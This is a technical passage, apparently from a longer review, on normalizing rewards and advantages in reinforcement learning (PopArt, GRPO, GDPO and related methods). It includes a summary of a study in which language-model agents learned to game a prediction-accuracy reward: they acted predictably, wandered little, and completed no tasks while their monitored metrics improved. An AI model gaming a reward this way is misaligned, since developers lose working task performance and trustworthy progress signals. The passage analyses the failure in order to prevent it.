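Substituting these into the formula for V(s) gives exactly the old prediction. For example, let σ = 1, μ = 0 and n(s) = 2, so that V(s) = 2. If a run of high scores raises σ to 4 and μ to 1, the uncorrected prediction would become 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. The correction changes n(s) to (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, so the prediction remains 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2.

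A small regression experiment showed the effect of this correction separately from that of normalization. A network learned to output integers up to 1,023 from their binary digits, but every thousandth example had the target 65,535. Without normalization, the network learned slowly because the best step size had to be small enough to handle the rare large targets. With normalization but no correction, it learned faster but made large errors on ordinary numbers after each large target. PopArt, which combines normalization with the correction, avoided both the slow learning and these errors.

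On 57 Atari games with unclipped rewards, the typical gradient length varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude without PopArt and by less than two with it. The agent with PopArt scored at least as well as the agent with clipped rewards on 32 of the games, and the median difference was 0.4%. Scores fell on some games because removing the clipping changes the problem the agent solves. In Time Pilot, the agent with PopArt learned to shoot a mothership quickly for many points, but the clipped agent's safer strategy earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents disregard rewards more than about a dozen seconds away.

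### PopArt for the policy

The 2016 agent chose actions from its value estimates and had no separate policy. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended the method to actor-critic training by using the normalized quantities in the policy's update too:

A_t = (G_t − μ)/σ − n(s_t) = (G_t − V(s_t)) / σ

Under PopArt, the advantage is the ordinary advantage divided by the scale of the returns. Whitening instead divides by the standard deviation of the advantages. As the critic's predictions improve, advantages become small compared with the returns. PopArt leaves them small, while whitening rescales them to a standard deviation of 1.

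The best-known demonstration of PopArt is from 2018, when Hessel and colleagues trained one policy on many games at once, with a separate value head (an output of the critic), mean and scale for each game. Otherwise, games with large or frequent rewards would have dominated the updates. The tracked mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. The baseline, IMPALA, was the same agent without PopArt. The Atari figures are medians across games, where 0% is the score of a random player and 100% that of a human. The figures for the 30 tasks of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, are averages with each task capped at 100%.

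| Benchmark | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DeepMind Lab, training tasks | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DeepMind Lab, including held-out levels | 58.4% | 72.8% |

The gain came from the rescaling, not from the extra value heads, which make the network larger. On Atari, an agent trained with one head per game but no normalization did slightly worse than the baseline.

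PopArt can also help with a single task. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play a capture-the-flag game with and without PopArt. Averaged over 25 runs, the agents with PopArt consistently received more reward.

### One value head and one scale per stream

The same construction works for two reward streams. The critic has one head for the sparse return G_s and one for the dense return G_d, each with its own μ and σ, and the policy trains on

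A_t = w_s (G_{s,t} − V_s(s_t)) / σ_s + w_d (G_{d,t} − V_d(s_t)) / σ_d

Normalizing the sparse and dense terms separately has the same effect on the policy update as replacing their coefficients with w_s/σ_s and w_d/σ_d. Rare successes get a large multiplier, which falls as they become common. A dense return no longer gains influence just because it grows with episode length. However, w_s and w_d no longer set the exchange rate between the two rewards in their original units, which matters if those units are dollars.

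Hessel and colleagues did not test this combination. Each of their rollouts came from a single game, so no step involved a trade-off between rewards from different games.

Equal coefficients do not guarantee equal effective weights here, because σ_k measures the spread of the returns, while the update depends on the spread of the advantages. If the advantage uses the full observed return, its variance after division by σ_k² is the fraction of the returns' variance that the critic fails to predict. Suppose the critic predicts 90% of the variance of the dense return but only 20% for the sparse return. If both coefficients are 1 and the two streams' advantages are uncorrelated, the normalized advantages have variances of 0.1 and 0.8, so the sparse stream accounts for 89% of the total variance. A developer who wants each stream to have a particular share therefore has to measure the variance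 of its advantages.

### A stream that has been silent

A separate scale is most dangerous for sparse rewards, which seem to need it most. Until the household agent finishes a chore, every sparse return is 0, so each update multiplies ν by 1 − β and σ_s shrinks toward zero. Hessel and colleagues keep σ at or above 0.0001 to prevent numerical trouble. With their β of 0.0003 and one update per rollout, a scale that starts at 1 reaches this minimum after about 61,000 rollouts in which every sparse return is 0.

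Then the agent succeeds once and receives a return of 1. Hessel and colleagues update the policy before the statistics, so the program divides this return by 0.0001 and gets an advantage of about 10,000, while the dense advantages are around 1. Whitening the sum afterwards would reduce the total but leave the ratio between the streams unchanged. With the floor of 0.01 that McKee and colleagues used, the advantage would still be 100.

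Van Hasselt and colleagues update the statistics before normalizing each target, and they proved that this order keeps the normalized target from exceeding √((1 − β)/β) in size. For β = 0.0003 this limit is about 58, and a first success after a long run of zeros reaches it. Hessel and colleagues mention this order as an option but did not need it in their experiments. Their critic's targets included its own predictions of later rewards, whose errors would help keep σ above the floor, and their Atari runs also clipped the gradient norm.

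A single oversized gradient slows Adam's later updates. Suppose the first success produces a gradient 1,000 times the usual size. With Adam's usual settings, the denominator of the update rises about 32-fold, so ordinary gradients, including those from the dense stream, move the affected parameters about 32 times more slowly. The effect takes around 7,000 updates to fade. Limiting the gradient's length would prevent most of this, but it would also shrink every other contribution to that batch's gradient.

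A tiny scale can add noise to the policy even before the first success, when the sparse stream has not yet provided any information. If the sparse head predicts 0.001 in a state where the true value is 0, dividing the error by 0.0001 gives an advantage of −10.

### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid such failures. It divides the critic's one-step errors by a scale that depends only on rewards, returns and discounts:

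σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) E[G²]

Here R is the reward at a single step. The discount γ has a variance because the program sets it to zero on the last step of an episode. The formula approximates the size of the critic's errors early in training. Its statistics cover all the data the agent has seen, so the scale changes slowly.

They chose not to scale by the actual errors because errors shrink as the critic improves, and dividing by a shrinking number magnifies the errors that remain. In a simple regression problem with a target of zero, scaling by recent errors first sped up learning, then repeatedly made the error jump a thousandfold. Qi and colleagues object to whitening for the same reason.

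If a stream has never produced a nonzero reward, σ is zero, so the method divides by the largest of three numbers: σ, the typical noise in the predictions of an untrained critic (about 0.01), and the value that the formula gives for the current batch alone. Including the batch value ensures that the first nonzero reward affects the scale before it affects the network.

For 30-step chores with a reward of 1 at the end on success and a discount close to 1, the formula gives a σ of roughly √(2p/30), where p is the success rate. If the first success comes in the thousandth episode, the long-run σ is 0.008, but the σ computed over a batch of ten episodes containing that success is 0.082. The table compares the divisors in these illustrative calculations.

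| Method | Divisor for the first success | A success worth 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| PopArt, floor 0.0001, policy updated first | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| PopArt, floor 0.01, policy updated first | 0.01 | 100 |
| PopArt, β = 0.0003, statistics updated first | 0.017 | 58 |
| Return-based scaling, batch of ten episodes | 0.082 | 12 |

The experiments used a value-based agent on 57 Atari games, with one run per game. Return-based scaling made no meaningful difference with a single value head, which Schaul and colleagues attribute to Adam already compensating for the scale. They then tested an agent with ten heads that shared most of one network and predicted clipped and unclipped rewards under five discount factors. Without scaling, typical losses differed about a hundredfold between discount factors and even more between clipped and unclipped rewards, and the ten-head agent did no better than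 a single-head agent. The ten-head agent with scaling did far better than both the unscaled ten-head agent and the single-head agent.

This contrast supports the earlier point that Adam can correct the overall scale but not the relative scale of objectives that share parameters. But it is only indirect evidence for blended rewards. The ten heads interfered with each other through a shared network, but the agent followed a single head in each episode, so no policy update added their advantages together.

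PopArt with ten heads did almost as well overall, but its median score was much lower. It was also unstable on Asterix, where the score counter resets at one million and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's scale follows recent data, so it jumped after these resets, and performance repeatedly collapsed.

### GCR-PPO: keep the ratios and remove the conflict

A developer can use separate value heads without equalizing the streams. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, give each reward component its own head and its own advantage. They then divide all the advantages by one number, the standard deviation of their sum, because normalizing each component separately would erase the scales that the designer chose. For K components,

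Â_t^(k) = (A_t^(k) − μ^(k)) / √(Var(Σ_j A_t^(j)) + ε)

These sum to the ordinary whitened advantage. GCR-PPO changes the next stage by computing a separate policy gradient for each component and checking for conflicts. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, so a small step along one worsens the other's objective.

The designer first labels each component as either a task reward, such as running speed, or a regularizer, such as a penalty for high motor torque. When a regularizer's gradient g_r conflicts with a task gradient g_t, GCR-PPO removes the conflicting part:

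g_r ← g_r − (g_r · g_t / ‖g_t‖²) g_t

If g_t = (1, 0) and g_r = (−2, 1), their sum is (−1, 1), which moves the policy away from the task. The projection changes g_r to (0, 1), and the sum becomes (1, 1). The task's gradient share rises from −50% to 50%, although no coefficient has changed. When components of the same class conflict, the method treats them symmetrically and gives neither priority.

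Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 standard robot tasks, with ten runs of each method per task. GCR-PPO scored higher on 10 of the tasks, and the average improvement was 4.6%. Two tasks account for most of that improvement, and the average on the other eleven is about 0.6% in their published results. Four tasks showed statistically significant gains, including a humanoid robot task where reward rose from 277 to 330, and one showed a significant loss. Gains tended to be larger on tasks where more pairs of components conflicted, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

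The team also built two families of tasks that add goals for the robot's style of movement. The average improvement was 79.7% for humanoid running and 2.6% for throwing. The following comparison of the method's components averages results over the 13 standard tasks and these two families.

| Method | Standard tasks | Additional families | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate value heads only | 2.1% | −12.0% | 0.2% |
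| Conflict resolution without priorities | 4.8% | −17.3% | 1.9% |
| GCR-PPO | 4.6% | 41.2% | 9.5% |

Separate heads therefore contributed little by themselves, and priorities mattered only in the additional families. The separate gradients also made training take up to 54% longer.

Giving the sparse reward priority is the obvious choice when combining a trusted sparse reward from a final check with an easily computed dense reward from a judge, because the judge could still guide the agent wherever it does not oppose the check. Munn and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it offers no protection in a batch without a success. Once the critic expects failure, the sparse gradient in such a batch is close to zero, so the dense gradient has nothing to conflict with, and the shared scale enlarges the dense advantages just as ordinary whitening does.

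## Group normalization of a summed reward and the cancelled coefficient

GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but it computes a separate one for each prompt. A dense reward can therefore dominate the update on one prompt even when the rest of the batch has many successes. This can happen whenever a developer adds the rewards before normalizing the sum, as *RLAnything* does.

### Where the coefficient cancels

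Let the sparse reward r_s be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let the combined reward be R = r_s + λ r_d. The GRPO advantage of rollout i is

A_i = [ (r_{s,i} − r̄_s) + λ (r_{d,i} − r̄_d) ] / (σ_R + ε)

The bars mark averages over the group, σ_R is the standard deviation of R within the group, and ε is a tiny constant, as in whitening.

In a mixed group, some rollouts succeed and others fail. With eight rollouts, the standard deviation of the sparse reward is then at least 0.33. If λ is small, σ_R is close to σ_s, and

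A_i ≈ (r_{s,i} − r̄_s) / σ_s + (λ/σ_s) (r_{d,i} − r̄_d)

Here the coefficient works as the developer intended. The sparse reward dominates, and halving λ halves the dense term.

In a uniform group, every rollout has the same sparse reward, so the sparse term is zero and σ_R equals λσ_d:

A_i = λ (r_{d,i} − r̄_d) / (λσ_d + ε) ≈ (r_{d,i} − r̄_d) / σ_d

The coefficient multiplies both the deviation and the standard deviation, so it cancels. Suppose the household agent fails a chore four times and the judge scores the attempts 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001.

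The effective weight of the dense reward thus varies between prompts. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and λ is 0.1, one extra point from the judge adds 5 to the advantage in a group whose sparse rewards are all equal. In a group of eight with one success, it adds only 0.3.

### The share that remains as λ approaches zero

Ignoring ε, the squared advantages in any group sum to G, because the division gives every group a variance of 1. A group whose rewards differ by a thousandth therefore counts as much as a group that contains both successes and failures. If u is the fraction of uniform groups in a batch and e_mixed is the dense stream's average share in the mixed groups, the dense stream's share of all squared advantage is

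u + (1 − u) e_mixed

As λ approaches zero, e_mixed also approaches zero, but the total approaches u. The dense share drops to zero only when λ is exactly zero, because the uniform groups then have no advantages.

If rollouts succeed independently with probability p, then u = (1 − p)^G + p^G. With a 5% success rate and eight rollouts per prompt, u is 66%. The table uses these values and a dense reward with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every group and no correlation with success.

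| λ | Dense share under GRPO | Dense share with only the mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A developer who lowers λ from 0.1 to 0.01 because the judge has too much influence will see almost no change under GRPO.

Larger groups reduce u, the share of uniform groups, but slowly. At the same 5% success rate, u is 81% for groups of four and 44% for groups of sixteen. For a given average success rate, u is larger when success rates differ between prompts. If the agent never succeeds on half the prompts and succeeds 10% of the time on the other half, the average is still 5%, but 72% of groups of eight are uniform. The formula is also symmetric, so a policy that succeeds 95% of the time has as many uniform groups as one that succeeds 5% of the time.

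Such fractions occur in practice. In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with shorter reasoning. Early in training, more than half of the groups contained no correct answer, and groups with only correct answers persisted throughout.

The cancellation requires λσ_d to be much larger than ε. With ε = 0.000001 and σ_d = 0.2, the dense advantages fall to half their full size only when λ is as low as 0.000005. The dense reward must also vary within the group, since a judge that gives every failure the same score does not distinguish between them. If another small term also varies, such as a penalty for badly formatted output, both terms contribute to the standard deviation. The coefficient then matters again because it sets the balance between them, and if the penalty dominates, GRPO enlarges the penalty instead.

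Some training programs discard uniform groups. A filter that compares only total rewards will miss groups whose sparse rewards are identical, because the dense reward makes the totals differ. The filter has to check the sparse reward separately.

### The Dark Room study

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this effect in language-model agents. This preprint by a single independent researcher covers 74 training runs. Its title refers to a puzzle about agents that minimize surprise, which should retreat to a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

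At every step, the agent predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with what followed and computed an accuracy Φ_t between 0 and 1. The dense reward was the change in accuracy,

λ (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

with λ = 0.1 in most runs. Over an episode, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), which is never larger than 0.1, whereas finishing the task paid 10. This looks like potential-based shaping, a method of adding rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But the proof requires a potential that does not depend on the policy, and Φ scores the policy's own predictions.

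Most runs used ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores with up to 50 steps per episode, and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each of the 150 updates used eight tasks with four attempts at each. Wang repeated the main tests in WebShop, a simulated online store. A third environment, HiddenRule-Gym, was so hard for the smallest model that ordinary GRPO barely beat random actions, so the success rate had little room to fall.

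Proposition 1 of the paper gives the cancellation argument. In a group where every attempt fails, the reward of attempt i is C + λS_i − P_i, where C is the shared task reward, S_i the accumulated change in prediction accuracy and P_i the accumulated penalty for invalid actions. If λσ_S is much larger than both σ_P and ε, the advantage approaches (S_i − S̄)/σ_S. If the penalties dominate, it approaches −(P_i − P̄)/σ_P. Neither limit contains λ, so the coefficient matters only when the two spreads, λσ_S and σ_P, are comparable.

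### Normalization over steps

The code did not compute the mean and standard deviation over four episode totals. It treated every step as a separate sample and pooled the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values. This affects how large an advantage can be. A z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value differs from the mean, is largest when one value differs and all the others are equal. With the sample standard deviation, which has n − 1 in the denominator, the maximum for n values is

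(n − 1) / √n

After normalization by the sample standard deviation, the largest possible magnitude is 1.5 for a group of 4 values and about 14 for a group of 200. Wang measured positive and negative advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, which could not have come from normalizing four totals.

Pooling also explains why the limit on the episode total gave no protection. The normalization divides by the spread of the individual changes and never uses the total. That spread remains substantial as long as accuracy fluctuates from step to step. If each step's advantage depends only on that step's own prediction reward, Φ_{t−1} serves only as a baseline, because it is fixed before the agent acts. The update then favours accurate predictions at every step, regardless of the cancellation over the episode.

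### Collapse and rescue

All eleven ALFWorld and WebShop runs that kept a fixed prediction reward and the ordinary division collapsed. In ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model reached 34.4% success at update 25, began to decline around update 45 and fell to zero by update 85. The 8B model reached zero success at update 65 and the 1.7B model at update 30. At the end, all three models predicted perfectly but used all 50 steps without completing any tasks.

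A replay of the collapsed 1.7B agent shows how it did this. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent. A developer monitoring only formatting and prediction accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

The table gives the main results for the 4B model in ALFWorld. The middle column averages the last six checks during training, with 32 episodes each. The last column comes from 140 games that the finished model played.

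| Normalization and prediction reward | Late in training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, none | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| GRPO, λ = 0.03 | 0.0% | not run |
| GRPO, λ = 0.01 | 1.0% | not run |
| GRPO, λ = 0.1, all-failure groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Mean-only, λ = 0.1 | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Mean-only, none | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Reducing λ tenfold did not prevent the collapse. The largest advantages were about 7.2 at λ = 0.1, 9.1 at λ = 0.03 and 7.3 at λ = 0.01. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the baseline level. The last two rows also show that the prediction reward, once harmless, had no measurable benefit. This is not surprising, since mean-only normalization leaves it with advantages of about 0.1 in a task where the reward for success is 10.

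Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but discarded 23% to 77% of the samples in each update. At least in ALFWorld, the collapse therefore required the combination of the prediction reward, the division and the all-failure groups.

These conditions reinforce one another. As the agent drifts toward predictable behaviour, it succeeds less often, more groups become uniform, and the prediction reward controls more of the update. In a run with groups of eight, the fraction of all-failure groups rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1. Larger groups did not reliably delay the loss of success. The success rate reached zero at update 85 with groups of four, 135 with groups of eight and 80 with groups of sixteen, with the total number of attempts held constant.

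Wang tried to reverse a collapse by switching to mean-only normalization 70 updates after success had reached zero, but the agent had no success in the next 50 updates. By the time of the switch, its predictions were always right and it always failed the task, so every attempt earned the same rewards. A slow reduction of λ to zero also failed, but an agent whose prediction reward ended during the early period of improvement did not collapse and had 40.1% success.

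Another run replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4% late in training but never settled at zero. So amplified noise was harmful by itself, but complete collapse seems to require a reward that the policy can learn to earn.

### Which division is responsible

Other training methods help locate the cause. GiGPO, which adds comparisons between individual steps but still divides by a group's standard deviation, collapsed with the same prediction reward. Three other methods showed nothing like the collapse to zero: PPO, which uses a critic; RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing; and REINFORCE++, which divides by a standard deviation over the whole batch. RLOO reached 40.6% with the prediction reward and 44.8% without it, and REINFORCE++ reached 48.4% with it and 55.2% without it. Each of these figures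 comes from one run, and Wang treats the differences as noise.

In WebShop, the prediction reward lowered success from 60.4% to 1.0% with a small catalogue and from 29.2% to 0.5% with a large one. Mean-only normalization brought success back to 59.4% with the small catalogue. WebShop's final reward is a continuous score, so strictly uniform groups did not form. The paper attributes the failure to groups whose final scores varied little compared with their prediction rewards. The same problem can therefore occur when the trusted reward is not binary.

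The paper's evidence for exact cancellation is weaker than its evidence that the division is dangerous. The program recorded only batch averages of the two small terms, so Wang could not separate the spread due to predictions from the spread due to the 0.1 penalty for an invalid action. At λ = 0.01, the prediction reward for one step lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so its standard deviation is at most 0.01. The penalties have a standard deviation of 0.038 if 17% of actions are invalid, as for the healthy 1.7B agent, and 0.007 even at the collapsed agent's rate of 0.5%. The 4B agent's rate may have been different, but the run with λ = 0.01 probably did not meet the condition for exact cancellation.

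Division would still have enlarged the prediction reward about 25-fold at the higher rate of invalid actions, which may be enough to explain the damage. Wang's main argument for blaming the prediction reward is that the baseline runs had the same penalty and the same division but did not collapse. This argument does not depend on the sweep over λ.

The study has other limits, most of which Wang states. Most of the runs that test the mechanism used one random seed, and there are no results for the smaller coefficients on the 140-game test. The main comparisons all use one model family, one agent framework, one prediction-reward design and about a quarter of the usual training budget. Collapse can also have other causes. When the 8B model learned the correct predictions through a separate supervised loss instead of a reward, two of three runs still ended at zero. But Wang registered predictions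 for the runs before they finished and published the predictions that failed, including one that smaller models would always collapse sooner.

### Small differences among correct answers

Uniform groups become common again when a policy succeeds nearly every time, and developers often add a small reward for brevity at that stage. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) analyses a reward that multiplies correctness by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly less than 1. Wrong answers receive 0 whatever their length, so length creates no reward differences within all-failure groups.

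When every answer in a group is correct, group normalization can turn small differences in length into large advantages. With γ = 0.9999, four correct answers of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens earn rewards from 0.9048 down to 0.9021, but dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers of similar length, the advantages would be about +1 and −1. The shortest and longest answers to a problem the model has already mastered, only 30 tokens apart, thus get advantages of greater magnitude than right and wrong answers to a problem it is still learning.

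Kassenaar and colleagues removed the division for this reason. Their model, which chooses between three amounts of reasoning, reduced the average response length on a mathematics test from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. These results reflect their whole method, so they do not isolate the effect of the normalization.

A common precaution is to give the dense reward only for correct answers. The same example shows that this protects groups where every answer is wrong, but not groups where every answer is correct.

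Differences at low variance may also be pure noise. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and measured the gradients from each bucket. The gradient from the task reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from regularization terms, such as the penalty for drifting from the original model, was about the same in every bucket. The paper says that task gradients were still substantial when reward variance was near zero, despite carrying almost no useful signal, but elsewhere it describes those gradients as nearly vanishing. Its analysis uses advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation, and it does not attribute the problem to that division. Dividing would make the problem worse, however, because it gives a group with tiny random differences the same total squared advantage as any other.

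The paper's remedy is to rank prompts by reward variance before each update and keep only the highest. When λ is small, this would also remove most uniform groups. In the earlier example, such a group has a variance of 0.0004, while a group of eight with a single success has a variance of about 0.11. The ranking must come before normalization, which gives every group a variance of 1.

### The case for dividing

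With a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation has a serious argument behind it. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) interprets this division as an adaptive step size. A gradient gives the best direction only at the current parameters, and the curvature of the objective describes how quickly that direction changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is low, an optimizer can safely take longer steps.

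Ge and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with a reward of 1 for a single correct answer to each prompt and 0 for everything else. Let J_i be the probability of success on prompt i, V_i = J_i(1 − J_i) the variance of its reward, and X a constant that depends on the model's features. They prove that the curvature is at most

4 X² V_i

A prompt with low reward variance therefore has low curvature, so a longer step is safe. This bound alone would suggest dividing by the variance, but GRPO divides by its square root. A further result supports the square root by showing that the curvature stays below (5/2) X² √V_i within a distance of √V_i / X from the current parameters. The proof uses a step size that keeps each GRPO update inside that region.

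The resulting guarantee for GRPO is the guarantee for mean-only training multiplied by

C = (5/2) × the average standard deviation of the reward

over prompts and updates. GRPO has the better guarantee if C is below 1, which means an average standard deviation below 0.4. A binary reward has a standard deviation below 0.4 when the success rate is under 20% or over 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients and no interference between prompts. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but increasingly coupled later, so they also designed a variant of GRPO, with a different rule for choosing prompts, whose guarantee does not need this assumption.

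In their experiments with a 1.5B model on school mathematics, GRPO led mean-only normalization after 300 updates by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and about 7 on hard ones. The lead later narrowed but did not disappear. With a 7B model that could already solve most of its training problems, the methods were statistically indistinguishable over three seeds.

The argument does not carry over to a blended reward on a prompt that the policy always fails. With a single reward, the expected gradient shrinks in proportion to V_i or faster, so even after division by √V_i it vanishes as success becomes impossible. With a blend, the gradient on such a prompt is λ times the gradient of the dense reward, and the divisor is λσ_d, so λ cancels and the ratio does not shrink with it. Dividing may still give a sensible step size, but for improving the judge's score rather than the chance of success.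 Wang cites Ge and colleagues' analysis and presents the collapses as a limit to it.

### Mean-only normalization

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean and stop there:

A_i = R_i − R̄

The advantage in a uniform group is then λ(r_{d,i} − r̄_d), so reducing λ reduces the dense reward's influence on every prompt. In the table above, the dense share at λ = 0.1 falls from 66% to 1%.

Mean-only normalization gives less weight to prompts with rare successes. Under GRPO, a group with one success in eight has the same total squared advantage as a group with four, but under mean-only normalization it has 44% as much. The model may learn the most from difficult prompts, and the results of Ge and colleagues on hard problems suggest that giving them less weight sometimes hurts learning.

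The effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation isn't always noticeable. In *HPO*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model to diagnose faults in telephone networks with one binary reward. Standard GRPO finished with a reward of 0.73. A version that subtracted the mean but skipped the division, and also handled response length differently, finished with 0.72. With only one reward, removing the division brought no gain and little loss.

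The reward's scale also matters again. If a developer sets the reward for success to 10 instead of 1, the Adam optimizer offsets much of the change, but a separate penalty for drifting from the original model has a tenth as much weight relative to the reward.

Mean-only normalization also weakens the dense reward on the prompts the developer added it for. Where the policy never succeeds, the judge provides the only guidance, and with λ = 0.1 that guidance has little effect compared with prompts that do produce successes. Mean-only normalization also corrects the balance between prompts only within a batch, so Adam still enlarges the dense reward's steps during a long period without success.

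### One standard deviation for the batch

A compromise is to subtract each group's own mean and divide by a standard deviation over the whole batch:

A_i = (R_i − R̄_group) / σ_batch

All prompts in the batch then use one divisor, so the dense stream's share within the batch is the same as with mean-only normalization. The division also cancels the reward's unit, as in GRPO.

Bian and colleagues compared dividing by the batch standard deviation with ordinary GRPO, which divides by the group standard deviation. They cut off responses after 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which made correct answers rare. The largest advantage was 3.75 with the group standard deviation and 1.88 with the batch standard deviation. A lone success among 16 rollouts has a z-score of 3.75 if the code uses the sample standard deviation. With the group standard deviation, training reward dropped sharply near update 280 and accuracy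 on a competition test fell below 5% partway through training. Accuracy stayed above 10% with the batch standard deviation.

Ge and colleagues found the opposite with their 1.5B model, where dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked better than dividing by a shared one. The two experiments differ in tasks, length limits and how often the policy succeeded, so they don't show which version is better for a single reward. Neither tested a blend of rewards. Bian and colleagues also removed uniform groups before computing advantages, so their comparison shows the effect of amplifying rare successes, not of amplifying a dense reward among failures.

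Dividing a blended reward by the batch-level standard deviation has the same weakness as whitening. When every sample in a batch has the same sparse reward, σ_batch is proportional to λ, and the coefficient cancels as it does in a single uniform group. This happens less often with larger batches, but before the first success the sparse reward is the same throughout every batch, regardless of size.

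## Normalizing each reward separately before summing

The dense coefficient cancels in a uniform group because GRPO adds the streams first and then normalizes the sum. An algorithm can avoid this by normalizing each stream separately and applying the coefficients afterwards. Ichihara and colleagues published one such method, MO-GRPO, in September 2025. *GDPO*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, introduced another in January 2026, called group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO).

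### The two algorithms

For each prompt, both algorithms sample G rollouts and score every rollout on every reward. They then compute an advantage for each stream k and rollout i:

A_{k,i} = (r_{k,i} − r̄_k) / σ_k

Here r̄_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of stream k over the rollouts for that prompt. If all the rollouts have the same reward on a stream, that stream contributes zero.

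MO-GRPO adds up these advantages and uses the total in the policy update. Each advantage has a coefficient of 1, and Ichihara and colleagues leave other coefficients to future work. GDPO forms a weighted sum, A_i = Σ_k w_k A_{k,i}, and then whitens these sums over the whole batch.

Each stream's advantages average to zero within every group, so the batch mean is already zero and this last step only divides by the batch standard deviation. The division keeps the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards, since the sum of K uncorrelated streams with coefficients of 1 has a variance of K. The policy update then uses the same clipped ratio as GRPO.

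The coefficient has to multiply the normalized advantage. If a developer multiplies the raw reward by 0.1 instead, σ_k shrinks by the same factor and the normalized advantage stays the same. Ichihara and colleagues present this as a benefit, because developers can use reward models without knowing their scales. But if a program's coefficients are inside its reward functions, switching to separate normalization cancels them without any warning.

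### The coefficient in a uniform group

Let the sparse reward have a coefficient of 1 and the dense reward a coefficient of λ. When every rollout fails, the sparse term is zero and the advantage before any batch step is

A_i = λ (r_{d,i} − r̄_d) / σ_d

Normalizing each reward separately before summing preserves the effect of λ on the advantages. In the earlier example of four failed chores, GRPO gave the worst and best attempts advantages of −1.41 and +1.41 at any λ. With separate normalization and λ = 0.1, they get −0.14 and +0.14.

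The next table adds separate normalization to the earlier comparison and shows the dense reward's share of total squared advantage. As before, it assumes a 5% success rate, groups of eight, and an uncorrelated dense reward with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| λ | GRPO | Mean-only | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 49% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

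Equal coefficients do not produce equal shares here. The dense stream has a normalized variance of 1 in every group, but the sparse stream has a variance of 1 only in mixed groups and 0 in uniform ones. If u is the fraction of uniform groups, the sparse stream's share is

(1 − u) / (1 − u + λ²)

With u = 66% and λ = 1, the share is about 25%. It also changes as the policy learns. It is 7% at a success rate of 1%, 45% at 20%, and 50% at 50%. To get equal shares at a success rate of 5%, the developer would have to set λ to about 0.58.

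GDPO's batch step can cancel λ again. If no group in the batch contains both a success and a failure, the batch standard deviation is λ, and dividing by it restores the dense advantages to full size. Summing the rewards first and dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch has the same problem. MO-GRPO has no batch step, so it keeps λ even in such a batch, provided the developer adds the coefficient that Ichihara and colleagues left out.

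### Different rewards, one advantage

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to address a different problem. They observed that GRPO often gives the same advantage to rollouts that earned different combinations of rewards, and they call this reward-signal collapse.

Liu and colleagues first compare two groups, each with two rollouts scored on two binary rewards. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in the first group and 0 and 2 in the second. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −1 and +1. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, so their figures are ±0.71.) Normalizing each reward separately gives the second group −2 and +2, so a rollout that earns both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward. Mean-only normalization also gives the two groups different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1.

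Collapse can also happen within a group, where mean-only normalization doesn't help. Suppose four rollouts earn r_1 = (1, 0, 0, 0) and r_2 = (0, 1, 1, 0).

| Rollout | r_1 | r_2 | Sum | GRPO advantage | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
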